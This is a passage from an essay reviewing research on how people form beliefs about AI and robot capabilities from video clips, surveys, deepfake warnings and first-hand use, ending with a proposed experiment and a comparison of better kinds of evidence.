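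Experiments on related questions suggest the same thing. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) showed online participants two videos of a robot, 40 and 160 seconds long, in which it behaved either socially or not. Those who saw the social version rated the robot as having more of a mind, with an average of 2.39 compared with 1.79. The researchers found no such effect when people met a robot in person. A real encounter may correct the impression a video gives, or the effect may only be harder to detect outside a controlled survey. The study measured how much of a mind people saw in the robot, not whether they thought it could do practical tasks such as washing dishes.

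*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), a study of participants in Britain, also found that a robot's looks affect what people think it can do. It discusses the "perceptual belief problem", a mismatch between what a robot can perceive and understand and what people think it can. For example, a viewer watching a video of a humanoid wiping a table may assume that the robot knows what a table is and would notice a child's hand on it.

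### What people believe AI can do

Surveys are better for recording beliefs about AI than for checking whether they are right. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reported a July 2026 poll in which 1,110 US citizens compared AI with people on three kinds of question.

| Questions that require | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
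| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

On thinking in general, 33% said AI was better than the average person and 29% said it was worse. People who use AI a lot rated it higher on all three kinds of question than people who rarely or never use it. Heavy users may know more about what it can do, but people who already think highly of AI are also more likely to use it.

The poll did not compare these answers with test results, which would have been hard because "AI" could mean a free chatbot or the best agent available. The 28% who rated AI worse at complex reasoning might have been accurately describing the tool they tried. In a single post, Karpathy described the free voice mode fumbling simple questions and OpenAI's paid coding agent working for an hour to restructure code.

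Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found wide gaps between experts and the public on employment, the economy and healthcare. Those are mostly disagreements about how AI will affect society, though, and people who agree on what a machine can do may still expect different consequences.

Several laboratory studies that compared people's beliefs about AI with its measured performance found that people overrate it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people who read a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions, with its usual explanations, generally overestimated its accuracy. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves, and expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

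Other experiments found the opposite. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews work on both errors. In experiments it cites from 2015, people turned against an algorithm's forecasts after watching it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. It also cites 2019 research, with more than 56,000 people in its field studies, in which consumers gave less weight to algorithmic advice on tasks that seemed subjective or seemed to need human judgement, even though algorithms often did better at them.

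These results are compatible if people judge AI as they would judge a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this idea with 414 school maths problems. ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model, got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for people. How hard a problem was for people had no clear bearing on whether the model solved it. But participants expected the AI to do worse on problems that people found harder, lowering their forecast by about three points for every ten more people in a hundred who failed a problem.

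Participants then saw whether the AI had solved one problem and revised their forecast for another. They lowered their forecasts most after a failure on a problem that people find easy, and raised them most after a success on one that people find hard. Both reactions are sensible with a human student, for whom failing an easy problem is a bad sign. They were mistakes here because how hard people find a problem was almost no help in judging this model's ability.

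This may explain why clips of robots succeeding and failing both spread so widely. Backflips are hard for people and picking up a cup is easy, so a robot that does a backflip seems able to do anything a gymnast can, and one that drops a cup seems hopeless. Neither inference is safe, because the backflip may be easier for a robot. This explanation extrapolates from maths problems to robots, and no one has tested it with video.

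Dreyfuss and Raux also found that the AI's presentation mattered. In a smaller experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a maths task to a person or to the AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. The AI was better only at the tasks that people find hard. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for every task when it had a name and typed out its answers like a person, compared with 15% when it was presented as a plain "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact difference is uncertain. But if a name and a typing effect encourage people to generalise from human abilities, a humanoid robot's body and walk probably encourage it more.

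Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people how a language model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their view of how it would do on another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, it did not. When people did generalise and the stakes were high, a few examples left them overconfident about the largest models. Bigger models gave better answers, which led people to trust them on questions the models could not yet answer.

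### When viewers know that a clip is fake

A viewer whose confidence rose from 30% to 79% after watching a clip should return to 30% on learning that the clip was synthetic. The experiments with fake confessions mentioned earlier suggest that people's confidence falls only part of the way back.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a video of a fictional official apparently admitting to a bribe, or of a fictional vegan influencer apparently admitting to eating meat. Some first read a warning that the video had been identified as a deepfake. The table shows how many thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

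| Experiment | No warning | Specific warning | Control video with the confession drowned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, official (2022) | Not tested | 53% | 12% |
| 2, official (2023) | 86% | 47% | 10% |
| 3, influencer (2024) | 88% | 56% | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the warning removed about half of the video's effect (39 of 76 points). Across the three experiments, 45% to 54% of people who said they believed a warning and thought the video was fake still relied on the video.

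A general notice that deepfakes exist did not make people think the video they watched was a deepfake, but it lowered their ratings of guilt for both the genuine video and the fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such notices for that reason, consistent with Ternovski and colleagues' findings on warnings.

There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. The people who "believed" the warning apparently included some who answered only "maybe yes" when asked if the video was a deepfake, and a person who thinks a confession is probably fake may reasonably give it a little weight. The scenario was also invented, so participants knew only what the experiment told them about the official, and some may have treated the video as part of the story. The researchers say they cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it.

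A larger experiment with a different story gave a similar result. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, had 1,250 people in Britain read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a generated video in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake lowered viewers' belief in his guilt by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect. Warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video did.

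The researchers also gave the witness either a British or an Indian accent, expecting the Indian one to make her less credible and the warning more effective. The warning worked equally well with both accents. Viewers found her slightly more convincing with the Indian accent, perhaps because British listeners notice flaws in a generated voice more easily when they know the accent well. If so, the same should apply to movement, and people would miss more flaws in a generated humanoid than in a generated person.

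People can also recognize a fake without help and still think worse of the person it targets. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which participants found doctored videos of politicians far less believable than genuine articles, but the videos still damaged the politicians' reputations.

If a debunked robot clip also kept about half of its effect, a belief that had risen from 30% to 79% would settle at about 54%. Applying that fraction to robot clips is a guess, because feelings about a person's guilt may last longer than beliefs about a machine. In both sets of confession and accusation experiments, the warning also came before the video, whereas robot clips usually circulate for days before anyone exposes them, and many viewers never see the correction.

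### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have shown people a mix of genuine and fabricated AI demonstrations and then measured their beliefs about AI progress. The closest, by Wolf and colleagues, measured doubts about later videos rather than beliefs about technology. Even when no fakes are involved, how people revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one kind of task to another is relatively underexplored, according to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (2026).

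We can only infer how common each of the three errors is among viewers of robot clips. I suspect that rejecting everything is becoming more common, because warnings and exposure to AI video both increase suspicion of genuine footage. The same person could also believe a charming fake clip and dismiss a real one.

A useful experiment would ask people for the probability that a robot can do each of twenty named tasks, all of which outside tests have already settled. One group would then watch a feed with only genuine demonstrations, a second would watch one that also included synthetic and staged demonstrations, and a third would watch one with no robots. Everyone would answer again immediately and a month later. Comparing Brier scores before and after would show whether the feed had made people's beliefs more accurate, which a rise or fall in optimism alone can't show.

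### Better evidence than a clip

Laypeople can learn about AI progress in other ways, most of which distinguish capable machines from incapable ones much better than a clip does.

| Evidence | What it helps to rule out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A clip in a feed | Very little when fakes are cheap | Generation, staging, a lucky take |
| A long live stream by the maker | A lucky take, altered speed | A hidden operator, one well-rehearsed task |
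| A test by outsiders | Selective filming and, if they check, a hidden operator | Test tasks unlike the ones people care about |
| Trying the system oneself | Most tricks, for the tasks one tries | An old or weak version, too few tries |

In May 2026 Figure streamed its humanoid robots placing thousands of packages on a conveyor belt for nearly a week. Ars Technica's *The Internet can't stop watching Figure AI's humanoid robots handling packages* (2026) rightly called the stream a promotional demo, but nobody can get that much continuous work by picking the best take. The stream was much weaker evidence about other tasks, and it did not establish whether the robots were autonomous or remotely controlled by people.

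Tests by outsiders can settle whether an AI system can do what a clip shows. But *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* warns that strong benchmark results may lead people who work with AI to assume that the gains extend to untested tasks.

First-hand use is the best evidence of what AI software can do, and it is easy to get. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026), 36% of US adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, and another 30% did so between several times a week and once a day. Someone who doubts a recording of an agent booking a flight can often ask a similar agent to book one.

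Such a trial is more informative if the user finds out which version is running, since a free or outdated one can be years behind, and tries a dozen tasks with answers they can check rather than stopping at the first surprise. In a field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, parents saw mistakes by a generally accurate parenting chatbot. Some saw mistakes a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat in reply to a question about which brand to buy. Others saw equally useless answers that no sensible person would give. In the second group, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% in the first, although the strange answers were no better evidence that the chatbot was bad.

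Clips of humanoid robots are likely to mislead people for longer than clips of software agents, because few people can try the robots themselves.
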